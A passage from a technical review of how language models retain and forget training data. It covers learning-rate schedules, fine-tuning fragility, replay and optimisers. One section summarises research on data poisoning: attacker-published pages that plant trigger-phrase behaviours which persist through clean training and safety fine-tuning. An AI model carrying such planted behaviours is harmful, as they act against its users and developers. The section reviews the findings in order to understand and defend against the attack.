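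Liao and colleagues also suspected the measure. In a second experiment they trained a much smaller GPT-2 on one collection of text and then on another. Perplexity on the first collection kept improving during the second stage, because the model was still getting better at English in general. They then tested the model's recall of named entities, such as people, places and organisations. They gave it the 32 tokens before a name and checked whether the name appeared in the next 32 tokens it produced. Scores on this test fell markedly when the data changed, and recovered slowly if at all.

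The design of the test explains some of that fall. The researchers kept only passages that the model had completed correctly at the end of the first stage, so the score started at 100% and could only go down. They had also chosen names that were common in the first collection and rare in the second. A later experiment is more convincing because all the data came from one source. After a first pass, they trained the model intensively on selected passages and then returned to ordinary training. The scores on those passages again dropped sharply.

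Another of their comparisons shows how much the choice of measure matters. Just before testing a model trained on a shuffled mixture, they trained it once more on the test passages. Perplexity improved from 26.0 to 23.7, which would be easy to overlook on a graph, but the share of names that the model produced nearly tripled, from 0.53% to 1.45%.

They also tried to prevent forgetting by replaying old data. Every 100 steps, they made five extra passes over a random stored batch. This added 5% more computation and improved perplexity on the test passages from 26.0 to 25.4. Replaying passages similar to the current batch made perplexity worse. Part of the benefit of random replay may come from the additional training, since the ordinary model did not get the extra 5%.

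A more sensitive test can still detect the order of the training data tens of thousands of steps later. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested Pythia checkpoints for a correlation between the order of old training samples and the probability the model gives them. For data from the first 70,000 steps, the correlation was still there 70,000 steps later, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. If the test used all 40,000 samples, a correlation of only about 0.09 would produce that p-value, and position in training would account for less than 1% of the variation between samples. An effect this small is clear only in a large sample, which is probably why Liao and colleagues did not find it.

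### Counting learning rate instead of steps

If later updates cause forgetting, large updates should cause more of it than small ones. The number of steps since the model trained on a text would then be a poor measure of how much it has forgotten, and the cumulative learning rate, Λ, would be a better one. Chang and colleagues' results suggested this, since OLMo-7B forgot facts more slowly late in training only because the learning rate was lower. According to Bergsma and colleagues, work on AdEMAMix, an optimiser meant to forget more slowly, also identified learning-rate decay as the dominant factor.

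Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, tested this on a task far from ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned Qwen3 language models to act as an index of the web. Given a search query, the model outputs a two-token code that stands for one web page. The larger of their two released models has about 4 billion parameters and covers 201 million pages, which it learned from 1.13 billion query-page pairs. Each pair is a small fact with one right answer, and the pairs came in random order, so the researchers could measure how the model's retention of a pair depended on when it last trained on it.

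Training used AdamW without weight decay, so only later updates could cause forgetting. The learning rate rose to 0.0001, stayed there, and fell near the end. In the first round of training on the full index, retention depended on Λ as follows, where "retained" means that the right page was among the model's ten best answers.

| Λ since the last exposure | Equivalent steps at the peak rate | Result |
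|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.29 | 2,900 | Retained |
| About 0.42 | 4,200 | Half forgotten |
| Above about 0.56 | 5,600 | Forgotten |

The middle column gives equivalent steps at the peak learning rate, not actual steps. In a later round, the model trained for about 5,900 more steps after seeing pairs from early in the final decay phase. At the peak rate, that many steps would put those pairs past the last row of the table, but because the rate was falling, their Λ was only about 0.30. The model ranked the right page first for 88% of them, the same as for pairs it had trained on later. Many were popular pairs that it had probably learned in earlier rounds, so the 88% itself is weaker evidence than the lack of a difference.

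The value of 0.42 comes from one model, one task and one test, so it should not be applied to pretraining, although the unit, Λ, may carry over. In smaller experiments, the same researchers used a stricter test, how often the model ranked the right page first, and found that half of what a pair had added was gone at a Λ of 0.04 to 0.12. By contrast, Lesci and colleagues found that the average effect of a batch on Pythia's loss kept shrinking for about 25,000 steps, which would be a Λ of 2.5 even at a learning rate of 0.0001.

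The researchers also tested a rival explanation for the forgetting, that the model runs out of room. They trained five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sets of 8 million and 32 million pages. With the larger set, models generally learned less per pair about the first token of the code. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared only pairs followed by equal amounts of training. The larger set made the run longer, which led to more forgetting, but they found no measurable crowding out. They ran each configuration only once, and the models stored far less than published estimates of a network's capacity, so a limit could still appear at larger scale.

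### Exposures that come too late to teach anything

If Λ alone mattered, the best place for a text would always be the last step. Xu and colleagues could test this because they ran the last round of training twice, with the same pairs in the same order. In one run, the learning rate fell gradually from its peak over most of the round. In the other, it stayed at 35% of the peak until a short final decay.

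One comparison used pairs that appeared once, at a point where the amount of training still to come was nearly equal in the two versions (Λ of 0.45 and 0.44). Accuracy on these pairs rose by 6.2 percentage points in the first version, where the learning rate was at 79% of its peak, and by 0.3 points in the second, where it was at 35%. Since later training was nearly the same, the difference must come from how much the model learned when it saw the pairs. Later in the first version, when the rate was at 20% of the peak or less, the model learned almost nothing from new exposures.

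This experiment separates the two effects that a re-evaluation curve combines and shows how they can cancel out. Over the whole decay phase, the two versions retained pairs on established pages about equally often (77.4% and 77.3%), even though one had learned more from the early pairs and less from the late ones, while the other had learned a little from most of them.

### Batch size and raising the rate again

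Forgetting is measured here by Λ, which adds up steps rather than texts, so a bigger batch lets the model train on more texts for the same amount of forgetting. Xu and colleagues retrained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with half, double and four times the original batch size, changing the learning rate in proportion. Between Λ = 0.035 and Λ = 0.21, all versions kept about 70% of what they had learned about the first token of the code.

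Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves the total Λ of a run unchanged, because there are half as many steps at twice the rate. But the model learned more from each exposure. With the doubled batch and rate, the 4-billion-parameter model ranked the right page first for 43.5% of its training pairs, up from 37.9%. Using a larger batch without the higher rate made the results worse.

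Bergsma and colleagues found that this does not hold for very large batches. They varied the batch size from 63 to 8,064 sequences and adjusted weight decay to keep τ constant. The re-evaluation curves kept the same shape up to 2,016 sequences, but not at 8,064. In very large batches, the gradient mostly reflects what the texts have in common, so each text has less individual effect. They suggest that such batches could help developers avoid memorisation.

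Raising the learning rate again after it has decayed restarts the forgetting. Octen-WebGR's developers did this at the start of every round, and accuracy on a development set dropped by 4.6 percentage points in the second round and 3.6 in the third before recovering. The second round lasted 26,300 steps, mostly at the peak rate, which gives a Λ of about 2.5. That is six times the half-forgotten value, so a pair from the first round that did not come up again was very unlikely to be remembered. Overall accuracy still rose slightly from one round to the next, because the model was learning other pairs. Xu and colleagues now recommend not raising the rate again where developers can avoid it.

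### Learning from a text against keeping it

The Pythia profiles show two opposing effects of the learning rate in ordinary pretraining. Lesci and colleagues found that late in training, when the rate was lower, a batch had a smaller immediate effect than it did early on, but the model also lost less of what it had already learned.

A developer with good data for the last tenth of a run therefore needs a schedule whose learning rate has not fallen too low by then. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two schedules that fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. Under cosine decay, the rate is down to 12% of its peak when the last tenth begins. Under warm-up–stable–decay, it is still at the peak, so the first of the good data gets updates about eight times as large. Curated data in the last tenth gave the best benchmark score of all under warm-up–stable–decay, but scored slightly lower than ordinary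 data under cosine decay. The developers suspect that the learning rate under cosine decay was too low by then for the model to adapt.

The result needs repeating, because there was only one run of each kind and the differences were small. It also agrees with the Octen-WebGR finding about weak exposures only in relative terms. The cosine schedule ended at about 0.0001, which was the peak rate in the web index, where the model learned quickly. Which rates are too low evidently depends on the model and the task.

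A schedule could in principle make the finished model retain every part of its data equally. The predicted curve is flat when c^p · t^m is constant, so c must fall as 1/t^(m/p). With p at 0.5 and m at 1, c falls as 1/t², so an update halfway through the run would need four times the coefficient of the last one. The learning rate would have to fall even faster, since early updates also have longer to decay. Bergsma and colleagues note that schedules that fall this fast produce worse models than gradual ones. They conclude that some forgetting is desirable, because early updates come from a model that was still poor. In their earlier work, the best value of τ fell as the tokens per parameter rose, so a model that trains for longer should forget a larger share of its data.

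Developers can therefore mainly change which data the model forgets. The placement tests show that this choice involves a tradeoff. The code mixture replaced ordinary text wherever it was placed, and placing it in the tenth of training that gave the best loss on code also harmed the loss on general text the most.

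## Forgetting when training moves on to new data

When training data is shuffled, later batches resemble earlier ones, so training keeps reinforcing what they have in common. Fine-tuning stops reinforcing anything the new data lacks, so a model can forget general abilities as well as particular texts. Researchers usually measure this forgetting as a rise in loss on held-out pretraining text or a drop in general benchmark scores. Most of the evidence is therefore about abilities and shows little about whether models forget individual passages.

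### The learning–forgetting frontier

How much a model forgets in fine-tuning depends on how much it learns. A tiny learning rate would preserve nearly all the old abilities but teach the model almost nothing new. To compare two base models fairly, researchers fine-tune each one many times with different settings and record the loss on the new data and the old. They keep only the runs that no other run of the same model beats on both losses. These runs form the model's learning–forgetting frontier, which Watts, Li and colleagues used as their main measure in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*.

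The table shows two invented models. Each cell gives the loss on the new data, then the loss on the old.

| Fine-tuning rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.20, 3.00 | 3.20, 3.03 |
| Low | 2.60, 3.02 | 2.60, 3.04 |
| Medium | 2.40, 3.15 | 2.40, 3.07 |
| High | 2.30, 3.50 | 2.30, 3.15 |
| Very high | 2.35, 4.00 | 2.32, 3.40 |

The very high rate is off the frontier for both models because the high rate did better on both kinds of data. Model A is the better base model and stays slightly ahead after light fine-tuning. But once both models reach a loss of 2.30 on the new data, A's loss on the old data has risen by 0.50 and B's by 0.12. B is therefore the better choice for heavy fine-tuning, which a developer who compared only the base models would miss.

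### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found this kind of reversal in a real model. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the 2.3-trillion-token one and did worse on general reasoning questions. It performed about as well as a model pretrained on half as much data. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

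They found no such decline in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This would be expected if the effect depends on tokens per parameter, as forgetting seemed to in the insertion experiments. In that case, OLMo-7B would need about 15 trillion tokens to reach the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To remove that difference, the researchers trained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Then they added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. At first the gains from extra pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity, but eventually more pretraining made the noisy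 models worse.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Using a lower rate on models with longer pretraining only sometimes compensates. When the rate was tuned for the new task, longer pretraining still eventually made 30-million-parameter models worse on web text for four of six fine-tuning datasets, and worse on the new task itself for two.

A simple model shows how sensitivity could grow. A two-layer linear network that starts from small weights learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose each of its two weight matrices is d by d, and someone adds noise with standard deviation γ to every weight. Learning one more pattern, of strength σ, then changes the noisy network's loss by at least

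(2dγ² − σ) σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 0.2 lowers the undisturbed network's loss by about 0.04 but raises the noisy network's loss by at least 0.06. Each learned pattern increases the loss that noise causes, and for weak patterns this increase is larger than the gain from learning them.

### Sharp minima and the learning rate

Near the end of pretraining, the slope of the loss is close to zero. A small change to the weights then raises the loss on the old data by roughly

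½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

Researchers call a model sharp if the curvature of the loss around its weights is high. Two models with the same loss but different sharpness can therefore forget very different amounts after the same fine-tuning update.

The learning rate limits how sharp a model can become. In the one-weight model described earlier, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the best value by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. If h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the best value and leaves the weight further from it than before. Training at a high rate therefore keeps the weight out of very sharp regions, and lowering the rate lets it enter them. This analysis leaves out the effects of AdamW and random batches, so researchers have to check whether the result holds for language models.

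Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated sharpness by adding noise to published checkpoints and measuring how much their predictions changed. The timing of the rise in sharpness was clearest in SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, which used a warm-up–stable–decay schedule. Their sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and climbed steeply once the rate began to fall. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM checkpoints from before and after that point, forgetting was sharply higher in the later ones.

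The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Developers often change the data mixture when the decay begins, and that change could also contribute. Watts and colleagues tested the effect more directly by varying the schedule themselves. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on computer code. A decay over the last 20% of pretraining gave the lowest pretraining loss, but a decay over the last 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best frontier. Higher peak rates also improved the frontier, even when they were high enough to make the base model worse.

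Decay to a lower learning rate can't fully explain the fragility caused by overtraining, though. Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero for all their small models, and the models still became more fragile when trained on more tokens. This is possibly because a longer run with cosine decay also spends more steps at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to build up. The experiments did not separate the effect of those extra steps from that of the number of tokens.

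Watts and colleagues also reduced sharpness directly, using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low, but roughly doubles the compute per step. When two 60-million-parameter models had learned the code equally well, the loss on pretraining data had risen by 0.1 in the SAM model and 0.5 in the AdamW model. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so slower training alone does not explain the benefit.

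In a larger test, the researchers used SAM only for the final 50 billion tokens of training OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion. The resulting base model had a slightly lower benchmark average than one finished without SAM (42.9 against 43.2). But it lost 31% less performance after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another, and 35% less after instruction tuning. It showed no such improvement after fine-tuning on text about music.

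The curvature formula is approximate. In the 60-million-parameter models, it usually overestimated forgetting, especially after long pretraining. It is more reliable for predicting which of two models will forget more than for predicting how much each will forget.

### Protection now, fragility later

A falling learning rate protects recently seen data because the cumulative learning rate after that data, Λ, is small. Further training, such as fine-tuning, ends this protection by adding to Λ. Each update may also cause more forgetting than before because the loss is sharper after the decay. If the decay doubles the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, an update of the same length will cause about twice as much forgetting. Comparing Λ across the two stages would miss this effect because Λ does not include curvature.

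The best schedule therefore depends on the developer's plans for the model. A developer who intends to use the base model unchanged has good reason to choose the decay that gives the lowest loss, while one who expects heavy fine-tuning may do better with a shorter decay or none. Yano and colleagues similarly got better results after fine-tuning when they left out the decay. Another option is to use SAM only during the decay. In the 60-million-parameter models, this kept much of SAM's benefit and added about 10% to the training compute, instead of doubling it.

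These experiments measured loss on pretraining data as a whole, so they do not show whether fine-tuning does more harm to what the model learned during the decay phase, when many developers use their best data, than to what it learned earlier. The baseline optimiser was AdamW, and a model trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, might respond differently.

### Small steps and spare capacity

A higher learning rate in fine-tuning increases forgetting, the opposite of its effect in pretraining. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters. Among runs that fitted the new data equally well, those with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Early in fine-tuning, doubling the length of a step roughly doubled the change in the model's internal representations but less than doubled the improvement on the new data. Larger steps therefore changed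 the representations more for the same improvement.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, also found less forgetting at lower learning rates, up to a limit. Once the rate was low enough, halving it brought no further benefit and doubled the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, so the cumulative learning rate stayed the same.

A low learning rate can't help if a model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models on either 20 or 17,000 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on English. The model pretrained on less data improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the other lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Common estimates put a network's storage capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or at most 3 megabytes for a model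 this small.

A shortage of capacity may therefore contribute to overtraining in small models. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because lower learning rates in fine-tuning reduce forgetting at the same loss, which a shortage of capacity alone would not explain. Marek and colleagues saw the problem in models close to their capacity limit, whereas the models in Xu and colleagues' web index were not close to it and showed no measurable crowding out.

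### Replaying old data

Replay means training on old data alongside the new. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) describes it as minimising a weighted sum of the two losses:

(1 − p) × (loss on new data) + p × (loss on pretraining data)

where p is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. A p of 1% was enough to prevent the model from forgetting its pretraining data. Liao and colleagues gained much less from replay during ordinary pretraining, perhaps because the normal data already contained plenty of similar text.

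Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often don't have its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues instead used text sampled from a copy of the model that they froze before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model being fine-tuned whenever its probabilities on that text differed from those of the frozen copy.

In one test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four simple tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one, but it retained all four tasks with self-generated replay. Replaying self-generated text also worked about as well as replaying real pretraining data in a 205-million-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics.

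The form of the penalty matters when the replay text comes from another source. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. For replay, they used either samples from the model itself or text from another model's pretraining data. Penalising changes in the model's predictions almost eliminated forgetting with both. But training the model to predict the other model's pretraining text caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because that text was itself new data for the model to learn.

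Replay also allowed fine-tuning at a high learning rate, and so in fewer steps, without the usual forgetting. Most of these results come from models with fewer than 50 million parameters, and only Llama had a billion or more. The replayed text may not have to resemble what the developer wants the model to retain. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) derives conditions under which mixing in random or generic text reduces forgetting of memorised facts.

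### Mixing the later data into pretraining

Developers can also prepare a model by including some of the specialised data in its pretraining. To test this, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models on web text, trained them further on a target collection, such as writing about music, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. For some models, they also included target data in pretraining, without repeating any of it. The 135-million-parameter models received up to 0.3 billion target tokens alongside 8.7 billion of web text, or about 3% of the mixture. For the 1-billion-parameter models, it was 0.3 billion alongside 19.7 billion, or 1.5%.

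Early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on the target data immediately after the second stage, but after the third stage, the models with more early exposure had retained more. Those models had also trained on more target data in total, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which every model made one pass over it and only the share of that pass that took place during pretraining varied. Saving all the target data for the second stage gave the best results immediately after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better results after the final fine-tuning.

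The models that had trained on the target data most recently retained less of it, even though recent data usually has an advantage. Feng and colleagues offer an explanation based on a linear network. Some patterns occur only in the target data, and if the network has not begun to learn them in pretraining, it does not learn them in the second stage either. It then has to fit the target data by altering patterns it also uses for other text, and the final fine-tuning overwrites those changes. Early exposure to the target data lets the network learn the separate patterns, which the final data does not affect.

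In this model, the network learns a target-only pattern of strength β if αβ exceeds a threshold, where α is the share of target data in pretraining, so a small share can be enough if the pattern is strong. The theory probably exaggerates the contrast, because real networks can learn new patterns after pretraining and few subjects are completely separate from others.

Early exposure improved the frontier for all four combinations of datasets at 135 million parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the one exception was when the target was FLAN, an older instruction-tuning collection, where the trade-off between retaining the target data and learning the final task hardly changed. The trade-off improved with Tülu 3, a newer collection. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, in the second stage helped further at both sizes. Replaying a little web text in that stage helped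 the smaller models retain the target data but made little difference to retention in the larger ones.

The paper presents these gains as shifts in curves and gives no average percentage. In a related test, the researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B, a public model, on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured the change in loss on 50,000 of its instruction-tuning examples. Forgetting was about a quarter as large for examples that the base model had already predicted well as for those it had not, even when the instruction-tuned model predicted both groups equally well. But the base model may predict an example well because the example is easy or because the model has seen something similar, so the experiments that controlled exposure are better evidence.

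*Mix Early, Forget Less* also reports better retention when the relevant data makes up a few percent of the pretraining mixture, but it seems to describe the same line of experiments, so it adds little independent support. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends adding specialised data as early as possible, while accounting for the risk of repeating a small collection too often. It models test loss as the training loss, which falls during pretraining, plus the gap between the two, which grows, and uses this to predict when a larger share of specialised data will start to hurt. Datology AI, the company behind that study, attributes the better general performance to reduced forgetting during fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues never repeated the target data during pretraining, so their results do not show how much repetition is too much.

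### Whether harmful data washes out

Data that a model retains from early training can be harmful. An attacker could publish web pages that teach a model an unwanted response, perhaps one that appears only after a trigger phrase. Developers might hope that later training on clean data, and the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, would remove the response.

Two sets of experiments suggest developers can't rely on this. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models on data that included a very small share of poisoned text, then fine-tuned them as chat assistants. Most of the planted behaviours were still measurable afterwards. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack hardly changed as models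 and their clean data grew.

The second result seems to conflict with the dilution that Wei and colleagues observed in longer runs with model size fixed. But Souly and colleagues mainly compared larger models trained on proportionally more data, which kept tokens per parameter about the same. Larger models also learn more from each exposure. The second result therefore doesn't establish how long a planted behaviour would last in a model trained far beyond the Chinchilla amount.

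A rare trigger may also protect the behaviour from interference. If clean text never contains the trigger phrase, later training on that text provides little direct signal to change the model's response to the phrase. This resembles the separate patterns in the theory of Feng and colleagues, though they did not test harmful data.

Safety training is vulnerable to later fine-tuning because it usually comes after pretraining. Feng and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning quickly weakened or reversed it. A developer can't assume that fine-tuning will remove a harmful behaviour learned in pretraining, or that a safe behaviour added afterwards will survive further fine-tuning.

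### Lost knowledge and knowledge no longer expressed

A model that scores lower after fine-tuning may still have the underlying knowledge but no longer use it in response to the test's prompts. Cao and colleagues saw signs of this when facts that had seemed forgotten returned after unrelated training.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2025) reports that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt how a model applies its knowledge to an old task, while leaving much of that knowledge in place. The paper calls this spurious forgetting. Keeping the model's lower layers fixed during the new training reduced the drop in performance.

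*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) looked for this remaining knowledge inside networks trained on artificial tasks. After fine-tuning, the researchers could still detect features relevant to the original ability in the network's intermediate outputs, including when pretraining data made up between 0.1% and 50% of the fine-tuning mixture. This shows that the information was still there, but not necessarily that the network could still use it.

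Instruction tuning changed what Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct normally produced without removing its ability to write text like its pretraining data. When Marek and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens a text, with no question or chat formatting, it produced passages that resembled that data, including the start of a medical paper and some computer code.

Prompt format can also distort measurements of forgetting. Rofin and colleagues tested their base models without chat formatting, so some of the drop they measured after fine-tuning may come from the change in format. Their comparison between high and low fine-tuning rates is less affected, because all the models in it were fine-tuned on the same chats.

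Measuring loss on ordinary text requires no chat prompt, but the result can still be misleading. A model fine-tuned on code might predict code at the start of every document, so it would predict the opening of a news article badly and recover after a few sentences. Its average loss would rise even though it could still predict news. Measuring the loss separately at each position in the document would help detect this.

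Another option is to retrain the model briefly on the old material, as in the early "savings" tests. Researchers do the same after information has been deliberately removed from a model.

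## Experiments that compare optimisers

Nearly all the experiments described so far used AdamW. A different optimiser would change the weights differently given the same gradients, so it could affect both how much a model learns from a text and how much of that learning later batches undo. Researchers have mainly compared AdamW with AdEMAMix, which uses old gradients for longer, and Muon, which spreads each update evenly over many directions. Fair comparisons are hard because each optimiser needs its own learning rate, and one that trains a better model overall may do better on a test of forgetting for that reason alone.

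### A second, slower average of past gradients

AdamW steps along a running average of recent gradients. At the usual setting, β₁ = 0.9, each step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new gradient, so about the last six gradients carry half the weight. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, added a second average with a much longer memory:

m₁ ← β₁m₁ + (1 − β₁) g

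m₂ ← β₃m₂ + (1 − β₃) g

θₜ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ₋₁ − η · (m̂₁ + αm₂) / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here g is the current gradient, and β₃ is usually 0.9999, which puts half the weight of the slow average on the last 6,930 gradients. The factor α, typically between 4 and 10, sets how much the slow average counts. A gradient's weights in each average add up to 1 over all later steps, so with α at 8, the slow average supplies eight-ninths of the gradient's total contribution, spread over thousands of steps. In practice α and β₃ rise gradually during training, because starting at their final values makes training unstable.

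To measure forgetting, Pagliardini and colleagues removed one batch from the training data and trained a 110-million-parameter model with AdamW and another with AdEMAMix, each for 256,000 steps, or about 150 tokens per parameter. They then resumed training from several checkpoints with the batch inserted, and compared the loss on that batch with its loss in the run that never used it. With AdamW, the loss on the batch dropped sharply and soon rose again. With AdEMAMix, the drop was less sharp but lasted longer, and the batch still had a larger effect at the end of training than it did with AdamW.

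The researchers tuned AdamW first and used its best settings as the starting point for AdEMAMix. Each run had a control trained with the same optimiser. Poor tuning or AdEMAMix's lower overall loss is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. However, the evidence consists of curves for one batch at one model size.

Some of what looks like slower forgetting may be delayed learning. A batch's gradient keeps contributing to AdEMAMix's updates for thousands of steps, so the model is still learning from the batch while later batches undo part of what it learned. In tests on batches from different points in training, the loss on a batch often kept falling long after the model had trained on it with AdEMAMix, whereas with AdamW it rose sooner.

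The learning-rate schedule still mattered a great deal. In a 300,000-step run, the rate was constant until it decayed over the last 50,000 steps. Only batches inserted during the decay left a visible advantage at the end, though models trained with AdEMAMix again retained them longer than those trained with AdamW.

### AdamW's own momentum setting

Raising β₁ is a simpler way to lengthen AdamW's memory, but it did not lower the loss when Pagliardini and colleagues tried values from 0.99 to 0.99999 in place of 0.9, both from the start of training and from a later checkpoint. Large changes to AdamW's running averages also had little effect on retention in Bergsma and colleagues' tests, barely altering the shape of the re-evaluation curve.

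The small size of the change helps to explain this null result. Raising β₁ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the time a gradient takes to make half its contribution from about 6 steps to about 68, which is still a tiny part of a run with tens of thousands of steps. The total contribution stays the same. AdEMAMix makes the delay about a hundred times longer than that and multiplies the total contribution.

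### Larger weights that turn more slowly

AdEMAMix also trains better models. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it on 101 billion tokens matched an AdamW model trained on 197 billion. In *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization*, Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026) found that much of the benefit comes from an indirect effect on the size of the weights, rather than from useful information in old gradients.

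Language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network to a standard size. Doubling every weight in a matrix therefore hardly changes the model's output, which depends mainly on the direction of the weights. A step of a given length turns larger weights less, so increasing their size acts like lowering the learning rate. For example, a step of length 0.01 turns weights of total size 1 by about 0.6 degrees, but weights of total size 6 by only about 0.1 degrees.

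Successive AdEMAMix updates share thousands of old gradients, so they point partly the same way and add up where AdamW's would cancel. In 124-million-parameter models trained with the same learning rate and weight decay, AdEMAMix's weights grew to about six times the size of AdamW's and changed direction about one-sixth as fast. The slow average of gradients contributed only about 5% of each update's squared length, including its overlap with the fast average.

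To test how much this matters, Graldi and colleagues recorded the size of each weight matrix throughout training with one optimiser. They then trained a model with the other optimiser, rescaling each matrix to the recorded size after every step without changing its direction. They tuned the learning rate separately for all four combinations, held it constant after warm-up, and averaged the final loss over three runs.

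| Optimiser | Source of the weight sizes | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | AdamW | 3.283 |
| AdamW | AdEMAMix | 3.221 |
| AdEMAMix | AdamW | 3.273 |
| AdEMAMix | AdEMAMix | 3.209 |

AdamW closed 84% of the gap with AdEMAMix's weight sizes, and the reverse swap removed 86% of AdEMAMix's advantage. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.002, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

As this account predicts, switching off the slow average partway through a run made the loss dip and then rebound. The loss dipped, as it does when the learning rate drops, because the updates became smaller while the weights were still large. As weight decay shrank the weights, their direction began to change faster again and the loss rose.

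The effect is less clear with cosine decay, which already makes the weights change more slowly. The gap between the optimisers was only 0.030 under this schedule, and giving AdamW AdEMAMix's weight sizes helped at one peak learning rate but hurt at another. Holding the weights at a fixed size throughout training reduced the gap to 0.009. All these models were trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the results could differ for larger models or longer runs.

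The slow average still distinguishes AdEMAMix, but most of its benefit to the final loss at a constant learning rate seems to come from turning the weights more slowly. This might also explain some of the slower forgetting, since later batches should do less damage if they turn the weights less. It would not explain why a model keeps learning from a batch it has already used. Graldi and colleagues measured final loss, not the retention of particular texts, so their swaps cannot show how much each process contributes to the slower forgetting. Inserting a marked batch into training runs with all four combinations would test this directly.

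Bergsma and colleagues' extra training on mathematics showed that a lower final loss need not come with better retention. The cumulative learning rate, Λ, is a poor measure for comparing optimisers because, depending on weight size, the same learning rate can rotate one model's weights several times as fast as another's.

### Muon and rare associations

AdamW scales each weight's update separately. Muon treats a whole weight matrix as one object:

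Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

θₜ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ₋₁ − η · Orth(Mₜ)

G is the gradient for the matrix, M accumulates past gradients, and μ sets how long they last. The function Orth uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, a sum of input–output patterns whose strengths (singular values) are listed in Σ. Muon discards the strengths and keeps UVᵀ. If three patterns in M have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, the first dominates an ordinary gradient step, but Muon gives all three a strength of 1. Computing this exactly is slow, so developers approximate it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Models trained with Muon usually still use AdamW for the embeddings and the output layer.

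Early versions of Muon had no weight decay, but large-scale versions include it, as the formula does. With weight decay, the normalised memory length τ also applies to Muon's updates, although interference from other batches may differ.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, argue that giving the patterns in an update equal strength helps a model learn rare facts. Common facts produce the strongest patterns in the gradient, and an ordinary update mostly follows those. In a test where some facts appeared far more often than others, both Muon and Adam (the basis of AdamW) learned the common facts well, but Muon did better on the rare ones.

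The researchers also applied Muon to only some parts of a 160-million-parameter model. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.924 with Adam throughout and 3.565 with Muon throughout. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content between positions gave a loss of 3.586, or 94% of the improvement. Using it only for the matrices that determine which positions attend to each other gave 9%. This result fits the explanation, because earlier work had identified the feed-forward and content matrices as where models store associations.

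The gap of 0.36 calls for some caution, because Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found a gap of only 0.036 between AdamW and Muon in a version of GPT-2 of similar size. The short run and different data may explain much of the difference, but Adam may also have been further from its best settings. The rare-facts test measures what a model learns from infrequent examples, but not how long it keeps them once they stop appearing.

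### Fine-tuning with the optimiser used in pretraining

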